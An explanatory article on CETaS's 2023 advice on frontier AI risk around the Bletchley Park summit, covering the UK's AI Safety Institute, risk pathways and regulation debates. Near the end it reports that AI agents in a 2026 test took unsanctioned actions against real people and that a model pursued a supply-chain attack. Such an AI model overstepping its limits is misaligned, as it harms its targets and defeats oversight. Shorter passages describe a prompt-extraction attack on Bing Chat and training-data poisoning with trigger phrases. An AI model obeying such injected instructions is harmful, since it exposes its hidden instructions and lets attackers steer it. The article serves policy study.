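# CETaS on the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit and UK frontier AI policy

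## The Bletchley summit, the UK's new AI bodies and CETaS

The UK government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended. That year the government also set up its first team for testing advanced AI models, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and then turned it into a standing body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which studies new technology for UK security policy, published advice in a briefing paper in August 2023 and a longer report in December. Its advice covered which AI risks matter, how they affect national security, and what the new institute should do.

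### CETaS and its sponsors

CETaS is part of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, which launched it in June 2022 within its defence and security programme. Its readers are mostly security policymakers. The institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) lists the centre's early subjects, including open-source intelligence (the use of publicly available information), machine learning in intelligence analysis, Russian disinformation and AI voice cloning. Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, called the centre "an innovative approach" in techUK's *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022) and "an invaluable partner" a year later.

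Much of the funding comes from the same security community. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) thank the Turing's Defence and Security Programme for supporting their research, as CETaS publications typically do. The Ministry of Defence and GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, have taken part in that programme openly since its foundation, according to The Stack's *MI5 revealed as silent partner to Alan Turing Institute since 2017*. MI5, the domestic security service, joined in 2017 but did not disclose its involvement until August 2022. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2023–24* (2024), £20.4 million of the institute's £45 million income that year came from the public research councils, and £10.3 million came through the subsidiary that holds the defence and security commercial partnership. CETaS shares the programme with several technical research centres, so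 the £10.3 million indicates the size of the partnership, not the centre's own budget.

Some of CETaS's work is directly commissioned. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares intelligence assessments for ministers, asked CETaS to study how AI might support national security decisions. When Hughes and colleagues published the result in April 2024, the director of GCHQ and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee signed the foreword. CETaS has since had other sponsors. CETaS (2026) credited a centre at Imperial College with supporting a project that January.

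The Turing calls the centre's research independent, but the agencies that CETaS advises are partners in the programme that supports it. This arrangement gives CETaS researchers access to people who deal with threats professionally, and perhaps also a reason to treat AI as a matter for those agencies. The relationship has become closer since 2023. *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks*, from National Technology News, reports that Peter Kyle, then the science and technology secretary, called on the whole institute to refocus on defence and security. CETaS has continued to work on AI, and in April 2026 *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026) covered its new report on frontier AI.

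### From one researcher to a Taskforce

In January 2023, before the Taskforce existed, CETaS held a workshop with the government on the long-term national security risks of emerging AI, for invited international experts and the senior officials responsible for AI policy. The Alan Turing Institute said the workshop produced new insights into the risks and possible responses, but did not list them.

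In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million of initial funding. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June, reporting to both the prime minister and the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology. When he started, the department had about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience in the field.

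On 7 September, in its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name and explained it by describing the risks it planned to study. An AI system that approaches human skill at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one that gets better at modelling biology could increase biological threats. Hogarth wanted a neutral third party to measure these abilities so that AI companies would not be "marking their own homework".

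The advisory board reflected that reasoning. Three of its first seven members were national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Two were AI researchers: Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making language models do what people intend. The other two were a practising doctor and the prime minister's representative for the summit.

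Hogarth measured progress by the combined experience of the team's researchers, which after eleven weeks was more than 50 years, up from the three with which the department began. This is a loose measure of what a state can do, and the starting point was so low that almost any hiring would have looked like a large gain. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had promised deep access to their models. The Taskforce relied on outsiders for much of the testing, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that examined whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help, and Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm.

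### What "frontier AI" meant

*Frontier AI*, a discussion paper the UK government published on 25 October 2023, a week before the summit, defines frontier AI as models that can do many different kinds of task and are at least as capable as the best models of the day. The first condition excludes powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and DALL·E 3, which makes images. The second becomes harder to meet as the best models improve, and it sets no fixed threshold for computing power or test scores. In October 2023, the models to match were the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

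The government's definition of frontier AI excludes image generators, so it only partly overlaps with the subject of CETaS's December report. That report is about generative AI, which includes tools for making fake pictures and cloning voices as well as general-purpose models.

Much of the discussion paper concerns how hard frontier models are to predict. Developers can forecast fairly well from a model's computing power and training data how accurately it will guess the next word of a text, but not which skills it will have. Users often discover abilities that tests before release missed. Additions such as better prompts or software that lets a model browse the web can then improve its performance further, at a tiny fraction of the training cost. Tests before release may therefore not reveal everything people will later get the model to do.

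One of the two companion papers published with it, the UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, sorted the risks into digital, political and physical, a division CETaS also used that December. Officials expected digital risks such as fraud and cyberattacks to be both the most likely and the most damaging up to 2025. CIR Magazine's *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat* also reported that the government would not "rush to regulate".

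The discussion paper was also CETaS's most visible link to the official process. Its eight outside reviewers included Alexander Babuta, whom the UK government described as director of CETaS the following April. Bengio and Christiano, from the Taskforce's board, also reviewed it, as did Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI. The UK government thanked the eight for their feedback and said the paper represents neither their views nor government policy. Babuta's inclusion is good evidence that officials wanted a reviewer from security research, but it doesn't show whether CETaS agreed with the paper.

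### The summit of 1 and 2 November

Public preparation for the summit began on 4 September, when the government set out five objectives. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy and the industry body techUK each hosted one of the preparatory discussions. On 27 October seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, published their safety policies.

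Twenty-eight countries, including China, and the EU agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day of the summit. In the non-binding declaration, they set out an initial common understanding of frontier AI and its risks, undertook to build shared scientific evidence, and assigned a particularly strong responsibility for safety to the developers of the most capable models. According to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the countries also backed an international report on the state of the science, with Bengio leading the writing.

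Views at the day's roundtables varied more than those in the declaration. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of notes that officials discussed with the roundtable chairs, participants in the session on misuse concluded that GPT-4 and comparable models made it slightly easier for unsophisticated attackers to mount cyberattacks or design biological and chemical weapons. Those in the session on loss of control concluded that current models posed no existential risk, but that there was too little evidence to rule one out in future models. A third group thought known frontier systems already posed an "existential" threat to democracy, civil rights and equality. Many participants wanted governments to treat present harms as urgently as those at the frontier, and the UK government recorded this view without deciding which should come first.

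On the second day, a smaller group of countries and the leading companies agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before release. The companies promised to support independent evaluation, and the countries to develop their own testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". Participants left the harder proposals for later summits in South Korea and France. These included putting voluntary commitments into law, requiring developers to prove a model is safe before deployment, and testing models early in training.

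### The AI Safety Institute and the case for secret tests

The UK presented AISI at the summit as the next step after the Taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave its mission as "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. This mission follows directly from the concern in the October paper about unpredictable skills. The government tasked AISI with evaluating advanced systems, carrying out basic research on safety, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public through voluntary channels.

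The evaluations were to begin in four areas:

- abilities that help someone do harm, such as assistance with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, including bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions
- the strength of a system's safeguards against misuse and attack
- abilities that could lead to loss of control, such as deceiving human operators or self-replication

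Ministers also said that AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. Its research was to include "sociotechnical" evaluations, which try to measure the diffuse effects of using AI in society. AISI changed its name to the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but security had been part of its remit from the beginning.

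The UK government gave two reasons why the state should do this work. The first was that developers test their own models to no common standard, and nobody outside can verify the results. The second was that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. For example, to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a nerve agent, a tester has to know which steps defeat most amateurs and whether the model has got them right. States have good reason to keep that knowledge secret, and a company without it may mistake harmless text for a dangerous recipe, or the reverse.

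The argument is strong for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It is weaker for cyberattacks, where private firms hold much of the expertise, as the Taskforce in effect acknowledged by turning to Trail of Bits. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the government's other aim of providing publicly accountable evaluations, because outsiders cannot fully check a test that relies on classified knowledge. Ministers had made the same complaint about the companies. AISI also still depended on developers' voluntary commitments for access to unreleased models, which classified knowledge alone could not secure.

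### The two CETaS documents

CETaS's advice from this period is in two publications. *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, published in August 2023, was written for UK policymakers by Ardi Janjeva, Nikhil Mulani, Rosamund Powell, Jess Whittlestone and Shahar Avin. It was a joint paper with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank concerned with extreme risks. *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, by Janjeva, Alexander Harris, Sarah Mercer, Alexander Kasprzyk and Anna Gausen, deals with national security. It was still being written during the summit and was published on 15 December 2023.

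Both groups, nine named researchers in all, acknowledge the support of the Alan Turing Institute's Defence and Security Programme. They state that the views are their own and not necessarily those of the Institute or anyone else.

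## What CETaS advised before the summit

In the August 2023 briefing paper, Janjeva and colleagues told policymakers that the UK was "inadequately resilient" to the risks of AI. They wrote that delay could allow harms to spread, or make people too afraid of AI to use it where it would help. They also thought the government's positions were in tension. Earlier in 2023 ministers had published a white paper promising light, "pro-innovation" regulation, but by the summer the prime minister was regularly raising AI safety in diplomacy.

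Janjeva and colleagues traced this inconsistency to confusion about what the risks are. AI experts, unlike most climate scientists, do not agree on which dangers matter most. While they argue, policy stalls and the loudest voices, often from industry, set the agenda. Janjeva and colleagues proposed sorting risks by where they begin in the life of an AI system, so that officials could act at the source. Because they did not try to measure or rank the risks, they could put present and future dangers in one framework without taking sides, but the framework would not help a minister with a limited budget choose between them.

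### Twelve risk pathways

The briefing paper lists twelve risk pathways across three stages of a system's life. A risk pathway is a way harm can arise at a given stage.

Four arise during design, training and testing:

- **Data privacy.** Developers train models on personal data from people who never had a chance to object. Italy's privacy regulator investigated ChatGPT over this in March 2023, and the service resumed within four weeks after changes to how users saw its privacy policy.
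- **Security vulnerabilities.** Attackers may steal a model or trick it. Researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore earlier ones, and they found other ways in after the first methods stopped working.
- **Environmental damage.** Developers train and retrain large models many times, and the energy use adds up.
- **Dangerous capabilities and misalignment.** A model may learn to deceive people or help with cyberattacks, and developers have no known way to ensure that it follows their exact intentions. OpenAI tuned its InstructGPT model to be helpful, harmless and truthful, yet it gave detailed advice on committing a robbery. Researchers suspected that it had seen too few examples of harmful requests in training, and so had learned to be informative even when that was dangerous.

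Three more pathways arise once people start using a system. Accidents can happen because the system meets unfamiliar inputs, pursues a goal slightly different from the intended one, or is not properly monitored. Malicious users can use it for attacks or surveillance. The third pathway is a mismatch in tolerance for error. An advertiser profits from an algorithm that makes customers 5–10% more likely to buy, and a mistake only wastes an advert. But if officials use a similar algorithm to allocate public services, a mistake may deny somebody care.

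The last five concern the longer-term deployment and spread of AI, which can do harm even when no single system fails or is misused. They are disruption to jobs and the economy, discrimination, the loss of reliable public information, instability between states, and the concentration of wealth and power. Discrimination can come from too much data about a group as well as too little. Police records may over-represent communities that officers watch closely, while medical research has under-represented patients who are not white. Power concentrates because money buys computing power and data, which produce better models, and those models attract users who supply more data.

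The evidence for the pathways is uneven. The Italian investigation, the Bing Chat attacks and the InstructGPT failure all happened, but the main example of an accident, a traffic-control system failing at a busy junction, is hypothetical.

### The case for rules before release

Janjeva and colleagues used the framework to argue that some rules must apply while developers are building and first releasing a model. They reasoned that general-purpose models may improve too fast for anyone to foresee the risks they will create in every sector. They also assumed, largely implicitly, that rules for a sector such as health or transport take effect only once somebody uses a system there. They considered sector rules necessary but not sufficient, and wanted the early rules in addition.

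The premise about foresight rests partly on research into "emergent" capabilities, skills that appear in larger models and are hard to predict. CETaS acknowledged in a footnote that some researchers think emergence is overstated and arises partly because test material leaks into the training data, which makes models look more skilled than they are.

The premise doesn't depend on sudden jumps, though, because even a model that improves smoothly can be used in ways nobody listed. According to the UK government's notes, participants in one of the summit's roundtables thought models could connect to other systems in too many ways for anyone to anticipate the outcomes before release.

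Ministers had set out the opposing case in the white paper, where they proposed to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They argued that a chatbot that handles queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis. In their view, existing regulators knew their own fields and could weigh the risks of using AI against the downsides of going without it, while a new regulator for all AI would confuse matters.

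Some sector rules apply before a system is in use, such as the product safety law that covers medical devices when they go on the market. But that law covers the finished device, and the general-purpose model inside it may also power hundreds of other products. The UK government conceded that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit, and that a defect in one could quickly affect every product built on it. It still called action on these models "premature" because it feared stifling innovation, but suggested that developers might have to report models above a certain size. CETaS also saw a gap in regulation, but disagreed with ministers about waiting to fill it.

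The argument does not show which early rules would work. If nobody can foresee what a model will do, testers can look only for dangers that someone has already thought of. This favours reporting and monitoring, which help officials notice surprises, over licences that depend on a fixed set of tests.

### One risk through three stages

Problems that arise at one stage can carry over to the next. During training, for example, a model may acquire the ability to deceive users. Janjeva and colleagues wanted developers to test for high-risk capabilities like this before deployment, ideally with outside auditors. They warned that malicious users are more likely to exploit the model after release if developers fail to deal with the problem. For the period after release, they proposed monitoring, a shared record of incidents, and bounties for outside researchers who find and responsibly disclose flaws.

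Once such models are widespread, withdrawing one product no longer solves the problem. Fakes can copy the signs people use to recognise a trustworthy source, and voters may struggle to stay informed. The authors proposed coordinating watermarking, which marks content as AI-generated, and software that detects AI authorship. This is the weakest of the three defences, because a deceiver can choose a tool that adds no watermark. The authors treated both techniques as unsolved problems and suggested that the UK fund small pilot projects.

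### The nine recommendations

The briefing paper has nine main recommendations under three goals.

| Goal | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Visibility and understanding | Expand model reporting to regulators; collect and share analysis of AI incidents; track job losses, the global pace of AI innovation and public attitudes |
| Best practice | Promote training methods that protect privacy; develop impact assessments before deployment and monitoring after it; coordinate watermarking and the detection of AI authorship |
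| Incentives and enforcement | Invest in AI assurance (audits, standards and other evidence that a system deserves trust); set red lines in critical infrastructure; explore licensing, registration and liability |

Under model reporting, developers would tell the government what a model is for, how much computing power and what data they used to train it, and how it performed on standard tests. Officials could keep these details in a central register. Janjeva and colleagues argued that most knowledge of technical progress stays inside companies, which often have little incentive to share it. They cited the UK's existing information-sharing scheme for cybersecurity, but did not settle whether the law should compel AI developers to take part.

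In **incident analysis**, officials would systematically collect cases of accidents and misuse and look for patterns, as the non-profit AI Incident Database already does. This approach is useful when failures are hard to foresee, because officials can learn from a failure without having predicted it. But it depends on people reporting failures that may embarrass them.

A licensing scheme could take many years to build, so Janjeva and colleagues suggested starting with a register of who is training the most advanced language models. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to register. A later licence might depend on computing power, tested capabilities, the design of the algorithm or the intended use.

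The main objection is that licences protect large firms from competition. Felipe Thomaz, a marketing scholar, argued in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* that government approval before release would raise "very tall barriers to entry". The summit created no such requirement, but a licensing scheme might. Janjeva and colleagues also worried about concentration and listed publicly funded computing power as a way to reduce it.

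Liability law would make developers legally responsible for damage after it happens. The authors cited a proposed EU directive under which a court could presume that an AI system caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise. In the white paper, the UK government said it was too soon to decide, and that making developers too responsible for how other people use their models would discourage them. But it also wanted legal responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to identify and reduce the risk. For a flaw in the underlying model, that will often be the developer, who knows most about it.

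**Red lines.** A red line rules out a use of AI in advance because an error could be grave or irreversible. Janjeva and colleagues were thinking of autonomous agents, which generate and carry out their own sequence of tasks until they reach a goal. They wanted humans to keep control of functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. They also suggested that no system should take an irreversible action without direct human oversight or authorisation.

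In the white paper, ministers had refused to class all AI in critical infrastructure as high risk, giving the example of software that spots superficial scratches on machinery. The two positions are compatible, because software that spots scratches doesn't control anything. A harder case would be an agent that balances an electricity grid faster than an engineer could approve each step. Banning it would mean giving up a real benefit, and the briefing paper contains no test for deciding whether a ban is justified. Participants in the summit's session on loss of control agreed that some decisions should never go to an AI system, but the UK government's notes do not list any.

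### Criteria for global rules

Companies often develop AI in one country and deploy it in another, so domestic rules have limited reach. Janjeva and colleagues thought the UK could try out policies at home and then promote the successful ones abroad, helped by its freedom to set a strategy separate from those of the EU, the US and China. They gave five criteria for global AI policy:

- **Inclusive:** it should involve more countries than the leading democracies.
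- **Justice-seeking:** governments with little power should take part in the most important discussions, since their people may suffer disproportionately.
- **Interdisciplinary:** researchers who have long documented AI's harms need a platform alongside companies.
- **Information-democratising:** companies should share more of what they know about advanced models, without handing adversaries the details needed to copy dangerous capabilities.
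- **Adaptable:** institutions and laws must be able to change as the technology does.

The authors admitted that the criteria conflict, because including more countries slows decisions and including more disciplines makes agreement harder. They suggested an international scientific panel like the one on climate change, and institutions that could penalise governments. They also expected friction over whether global agreements would bind governments' own AI work, especially in national security, but did not propose how to resolve it.

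### The dispute over the summit's scope

Janjeva and colleagues wanted the summit to include a diverse, global range of experts from universities, civil society and companies, as well as people whom automation had already harmed. Elsewhere in the paper, they mentioned gig workers managed by algorithms, artists whose work had been used to train AI, and students whose exam marks an algorithm had distorted. They said present harms needed urgent attention along with near-term and more uncertain future risks.

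Ministers chose a narrower agenda. The UK government's introduction, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names misuse and the loss of control over advanced systems as the two priorities. These correspond to two of the twelve pathways, malicious uses and dangerous capabilities. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international forums and to domestic work, including the white paper. It planned for about 100 participants and invited the public to ask officials questions on social media.

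Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, some associated with the Turing Institute, protested in an open letter. They objected to a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote risks (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*). They wrote that for many people, harm from AI already meant losing a job to an algorithm or being unfairly profiled for a loan. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar point in a speech during the summit. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, she asked whether a patient's loss of health cover through a faulty algorithm was not "existential for him".

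Several academics thought the agenda ignored what was already known. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute told the University of Oxford that a decade of research had already produced ways to tackle today's risks. He said frontier AI should not become an excuse to avoid regulating those risks.

Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to the term "frontier model". In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*, he calls it a moving target that excludes existing models from regulation. This is a fair criticism of the definition used by leading AI companies, which covers only models that exceed the best available. The government's broader definition covered GPT-4, but not the older and simpler systems that make decisions about loans or benefits.

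Helen Margetts, who directs the Turing Institute's public policy programme, attended the first day of the summit. In *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit*, Margetts (2023) wrote that its narrow focus on frontier AI had lowered her expectations. She studies AI in government and democracy, and she thought those issues were relevant even to this summit because frontier AI was likely to intensify them. But she left believing the summit had made "definite progress", and she supported research into existential risk however likely people thought that risk was.

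Defenders of the agenda argued that it filled a gap. The CSIS commentary notes that other forums mostly dealt with different aspects of AI or consisted of richer countries, whereas nine countries at Bletchley, including China, Nigeria and Indonesia, belonged to none of the three main forums. Hawes and Hall (2023), in *After the Summit*, added that no other forum seemed about to start international work on long-term risk, and that doing so had not obviously held back work on present harms. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance initiative at the University of Oxford, told the university that participants had recognised the need to monitor the development of AI as well as its deployment. That was the central argument of the CETaS paper, and participants in a summit devoted to present uses might never have reached it.

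In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called the event a "major diplomatic breakthrough". He was involved in the summit himself, as he chaired a roundtable and his organisation, the Carnegie Endowment, had helped the UK with the event. He also wrongly wrote that all 28 governments had committed to testing, when only a smaller group had. Still, he reported that delegates disagreed about how wide the agenda should be, and that few denied the importance of bias, disinformation or lost jobs.

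Dividing the work between forums makes sense only if the other forums act. In the UK, the white paper left regulators to apply its principles to bias and other present harms, at first without any new legal duty to do so. Critics therefore had good reason to doubt that these harms would be dealt with.

The summit's guest list was harder to defend than its agenda. Hawes and Hall welcomed the summit's progress but accepted that it had left out many groups that champion human rights and safety. According to CSIS, most of the civil society organisations in town met at the British Library instead. The AI Fringe, a series of events held around the summit, included a wider range of people and subjects, but those people did not take part in the governments' negotiations.

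## How CETaS defined the national security risks of AI

In the August 2023 briefing paper, CETaS and its partners sorted risks by the stage of an AI system's life at which they begin. Security officials also want to know who causes a harm and whether it was intentional. CETaS addressed those questions in the December 2023 report on generative AI.

### Fifty interviews and a literature review

Janjeva and colleagues began the December report with four research questions:

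- What social, political and security risks does widespread generative AI create, especially through language models?
- What technology and policy would people need to tell AI-made media from human work?
- At which stages of the AI supply chain would safeguards do most to prevent misuse?
- What can governments do about the risks, at home and internationally?

The CETaS researchers reviewed the literature on the technology's development, its risks, its uses in intelligence work and the policy options. Between June and September 2023, they also interviewed about 50 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They chose the first participants for their expertise and found others through them (snowball sampling). Participants spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity. The researchers then looked for recurring themes in the interview notes. The evidence also included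 a closed workshop on terrorism in October and two small technical case studies.

Interviews like these are a good way to learn how a harm might happen. Someone who investigates fraud knows which parts of a scam take effort, and therefore where a chatbot would help. But the interviews cannot show how common or large a harm is. Interviewees mentioned disinformation more than any other risk, which shows that they were thinking about it in the summer of 2023. Snowball sampling can also over-represent people who know and agree with each other, and because the interviews were anonymous, readers cannot check for this. The authors usually wrote that "many" or "most" interviewees held a view, without giving a count. They acknowledged that nobody on the team was a legal specialist, which limited their analysis of the law.

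### Three ways to sort a risk

CETaS first asked whether AI amplifies a risk or creates a new one. AI amplifies a risk when it makes an existing harm faster, larger or easier to commit. A new risk has no earlier equivalent. CETaS classed most security threats as amplified risks.

CETaS separated malicious risks from incidental ones. A risk is malicious if a hostile state, an organised group such as a crime gang, or a person acting alone uses AI to do harm. It is incidental if the harm comes from a mishap or an unintended consequence. Incidental risks include improper AI adoption, which CETaS defined as the "inappropriate and misguided attainment and deployment of AI systems" and expected to find in critical infrastructure, public services, private companies and amateur experiments.

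Finally, they divided malicious uses into digital, physical and political security, following a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues. Digital security covers cyberattacks, fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Physical security covers terrorism and help with weapons. Political security covers disinformation and surveillance, including authoritarian governments using AI to control what their people read about their history.

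A faulty AI tool in a public service is hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a welfare office buys a tool that wrongly flags honest claimants as fraudsters. The risk is incidental because nobody at the office wants to hurt them. It is also improper adoption if the managers bought the tool to keep up with other departments, skipped the testing and let staff treat a flag as proof. If they tested it carefully and it failed anyway, the harm is still incidental, but the adoption was not misguided.

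Janjeva and colleagues compared such cases to the Post Office scandal, in which more than 700 postmasters faced prosecution over 14 years, mainly on evidence from a flawed accounting system called Horizon. Horizon did not use AI, but an AI tool could repeat the same injustice faster and in more offices, which makes this an amplified risk rather than a new one. CETaS used the digital, physical and political labels only for malicious acts, so they don't apply here. If a gang learned to word false claims so that the tool approved them, the same faulty tool would also create a malicious, digital risk.

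It is less clear why a wrong benefits decision is a matter of national security. CETaS argued that everyday errors and injustices could add up until the public lost trust in AI and in institutions such as the police and the courts. This is the weakest part of the scheme, because almost any government failure can damage trust, and CETaS did not say how much damage makes a failure a security problem.

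### Old threats at greater speed and scale

CETaS argued that calling these threats unprecedented is misleading, because most of them existed before generative AI. It argued that treating them as familiar would calm "unwarranted hysteria" and let officials concentrate on the areas where AI adds most to the danger.

Fraud was CETaS's clearest example, and the one interviewees most agreed on. Scammers used to have to choose between sending many crude messages and writing a few convincing ones. With a language model, they can write convincing messages in bulk. Interviewees disagreed about cloned voices. Some thought the technical problem was solved, while one pointed out that a voice that fools a distressed relative on the phone may not fool a forensic examiner.

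Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who attended the first day of the summit, reached a similar view from experience. He described his position in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. A "securo-pragmatist" sees AI as a set of useful technologies that create separate problems, some serious, which people can manage if they think them through. He recalled that governments had once warned in good faith of a "Cyber 9/11", a threat that turned out to be close to non-existent, while they gave too little attention to the software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale. He wrote that "hype hurts security", and wanted developers to build systems that are secure by design and to be liable if they don't.

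Martin and CETaS differed on how to organise the response. He thought there was no single thing called AI safety, since disruption to jobs and control of military systems need completely different measures. CETaS wanted central coordination across sectors because the same technology can be used in all of them.

The argument from familiarity is useful for deciding where to start, because banks, police forces and election officials already have ways of dealing with fraud and fakes. It is much less useful for judging how bad things could get. Whether a threat counts as new depends on how broadly one describes it. Breaking into a network is an old crime, for example, but an AI system doing so by itself has no precedent. A large enough increase in scale can also overwhelm defences built for a smaller problem. CETaS partly conceded the argument's limits when it named wholly new types of cyberattack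 as the most significant long-term concern. Martin's example has a similar limit, because one false alarm about catastrophe doesn't show that the next will be false.

### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

Second, CETaS argued that errors do little harm to an attacker but much more harm to a defender. If a model writes 10,000 scam emails and 9,990 of them fail, the scammer has lost almost nothing and still has ten victims. But if a model invents one source in an intelligence assessment, the mistake may reach a minister.

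In 2023 CETaS judged generative AI too unreliable for the highest-stakes work in the security services, especially where it would have to make a decision or where officials must be able to explain one. It cited an earlier CETaS article in which GCHQ's chief data scientist and Richard Carter recommended treating a language model as an "extremely junior analyst" whose work a senior colleague has to check. People are less likely to check fluent writing because they tend to take it as a sign of competence.

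CETaS was more worried about autonomous agents, which in 2023 often misunderstood the context of a problem and had no common sense about consequences. It still saw uses for AI in summarising public information, drafting reports and challenging an analyst's conclusions, provided that people frequently checked the results.

Mistakes by AI do less harm to fraudsters than to the people defending against them, but this isn't true of every kind of attack. A terrorist who follows bad instructions may be injured or arrested, and a state hacker who sets off an alarm can lose access that took months to gain. Some defensive mistakes also do little harm. A company that uses AI to search its own software for flaws can check each finding before changing anything, so a false alarm wastes only some time. How much a mistake matters depends on whether the user can fail and try again, and attackers can do so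 more often than defenders.

### Harm that nobody intends

CETaS's third argument was that security policy must cover people who cause harm by accident as well as adversaries, now that almost anyone can use the most advanced technology. The security community learned to anticipate adversaries when very few people had access to it. Many interviewees thought incidental risks were a bigger threat than hostile states or lone attackers. One with experience as a developer expected the most catastrophic long-term risks to come from accidents.

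CETaS blamed much improper AI adoption on the fear of missing out. A company might replace programmers with AI-generated code that none of its remaining staff understand, and pass the flaws on to its customers. Office workers were already pasting confidential material into chatbots. CETaS also mentioned AI-written foraging guides that mixed up deadly and safe mushrooms.

The mushroom guides are a consumer safety issue, and the claim that accidents outweigh attacks rested on interviewees' opinions. The UK government had already warned in Annex B, its forecast of AI risks to 2025, that inappropriate use by any large organisation could lead to cascading failures.

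Stronger evidence came from AISI's own work in 2026, when it disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. It later investigated why the model Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or suppliers they trust. No person had intended this, so in CETaS's terms the risk was incidental, but to the targets it would have looked like a malicious digital attack. CETaS's scheme assumes that attacks have a human attacker, which is not always true when AI agents carry them out.

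### What CETaS and the government expected

**Cyberattack.** CETaS thought generative AI would mainly help less skilled people try out attacks and gradually improve them. It had reservations about whether models could write attack code directly, since attackers would have to correct the results. In Annex B, officials thought it "unlikely" that generative AI would fully automate hacking by 2025, which on their scale meant a 25–35% chance. CETaS and the officials both expected attackers to target AI systems as well. CETaS cited an experiment in which as few as 100 corrupted training examples made a model respond negatively to phrases the researchers had chosen.

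**Disinformation.** CETaS expected AI to make false content cheaper, more personal and more convincing, particularly when a campaign combined text, images, audio and video. But interviewees doubted that AI would help get the content in front of people, which is the hard part. Investigators also tend to find campaigns by how accounts behave, which still works when the content improves. CETaS worried most about fakes released just before a vote, as happened in Slovakia in September 2023, because fact-checkers have no time to respond. Annex B was more pessimistic, suggesting that synthetic media could make up a large proportion of online content by 2026.

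CETaS thought chatbots were unlikely to replace the trusted personal contact through which most radicalisation starts, because they were poor at empathy and humour. It held this view despite the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, which it discussed. In 2021 Chail broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen, after exchanging more than 5,000 messages with a chatbot companion that encouraged him. CETaS expected extremists to get more immediate use from AI in making propaganda for people who already agreed with them. Annex B listed recruitment and radicalisation among the terrorist activities that AI could enhance, without indicating which was most likely.

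**Weapons.** CETaS accepted that chatbots make hard-to-find information easier to obtain, and cited an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training quickly obtained information relevant to biological weapons. But it noted that a beginner may not know what to ask or whether the answer is right, and that laboratory work takes practical skill. Officials agreed that physical obstacles would "almost certainly" still hold back sophisticated attacks up to 2025, although they thought the barriers were falling.

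The two assessments were similar, but the government's is easier to check because officials attached probabilities and an end date to their main judgements. CETaS more often wrote that something was unlikely "soon" or beyond "the current generation" of AI, and such claims are hard to prove wrong.

### Where the risk might rise sharply

CETaS returned to the subject in July 2024 to examine what would change its assessment of the risks. In *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) used published research and the views of government practitioners to look for "inflection points" in three areas: malicious code, radicalisation, and weapons and attack planning.

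At an inflection point, risk starts to rise sharply rather than gradually, perhaps because of a technical breakthrough, a change in regulation or a new application. CREST's *the growing importance of ai evaluation in addressing security risks*, a summary from a UK centre for research on security threats, gives examples. For malicious code, the point might come when AI can write sophisticated malware by itself or when several AI systems can attack as a team. For radicalisation, it might come when chatbots become more socially aware and persuasive.

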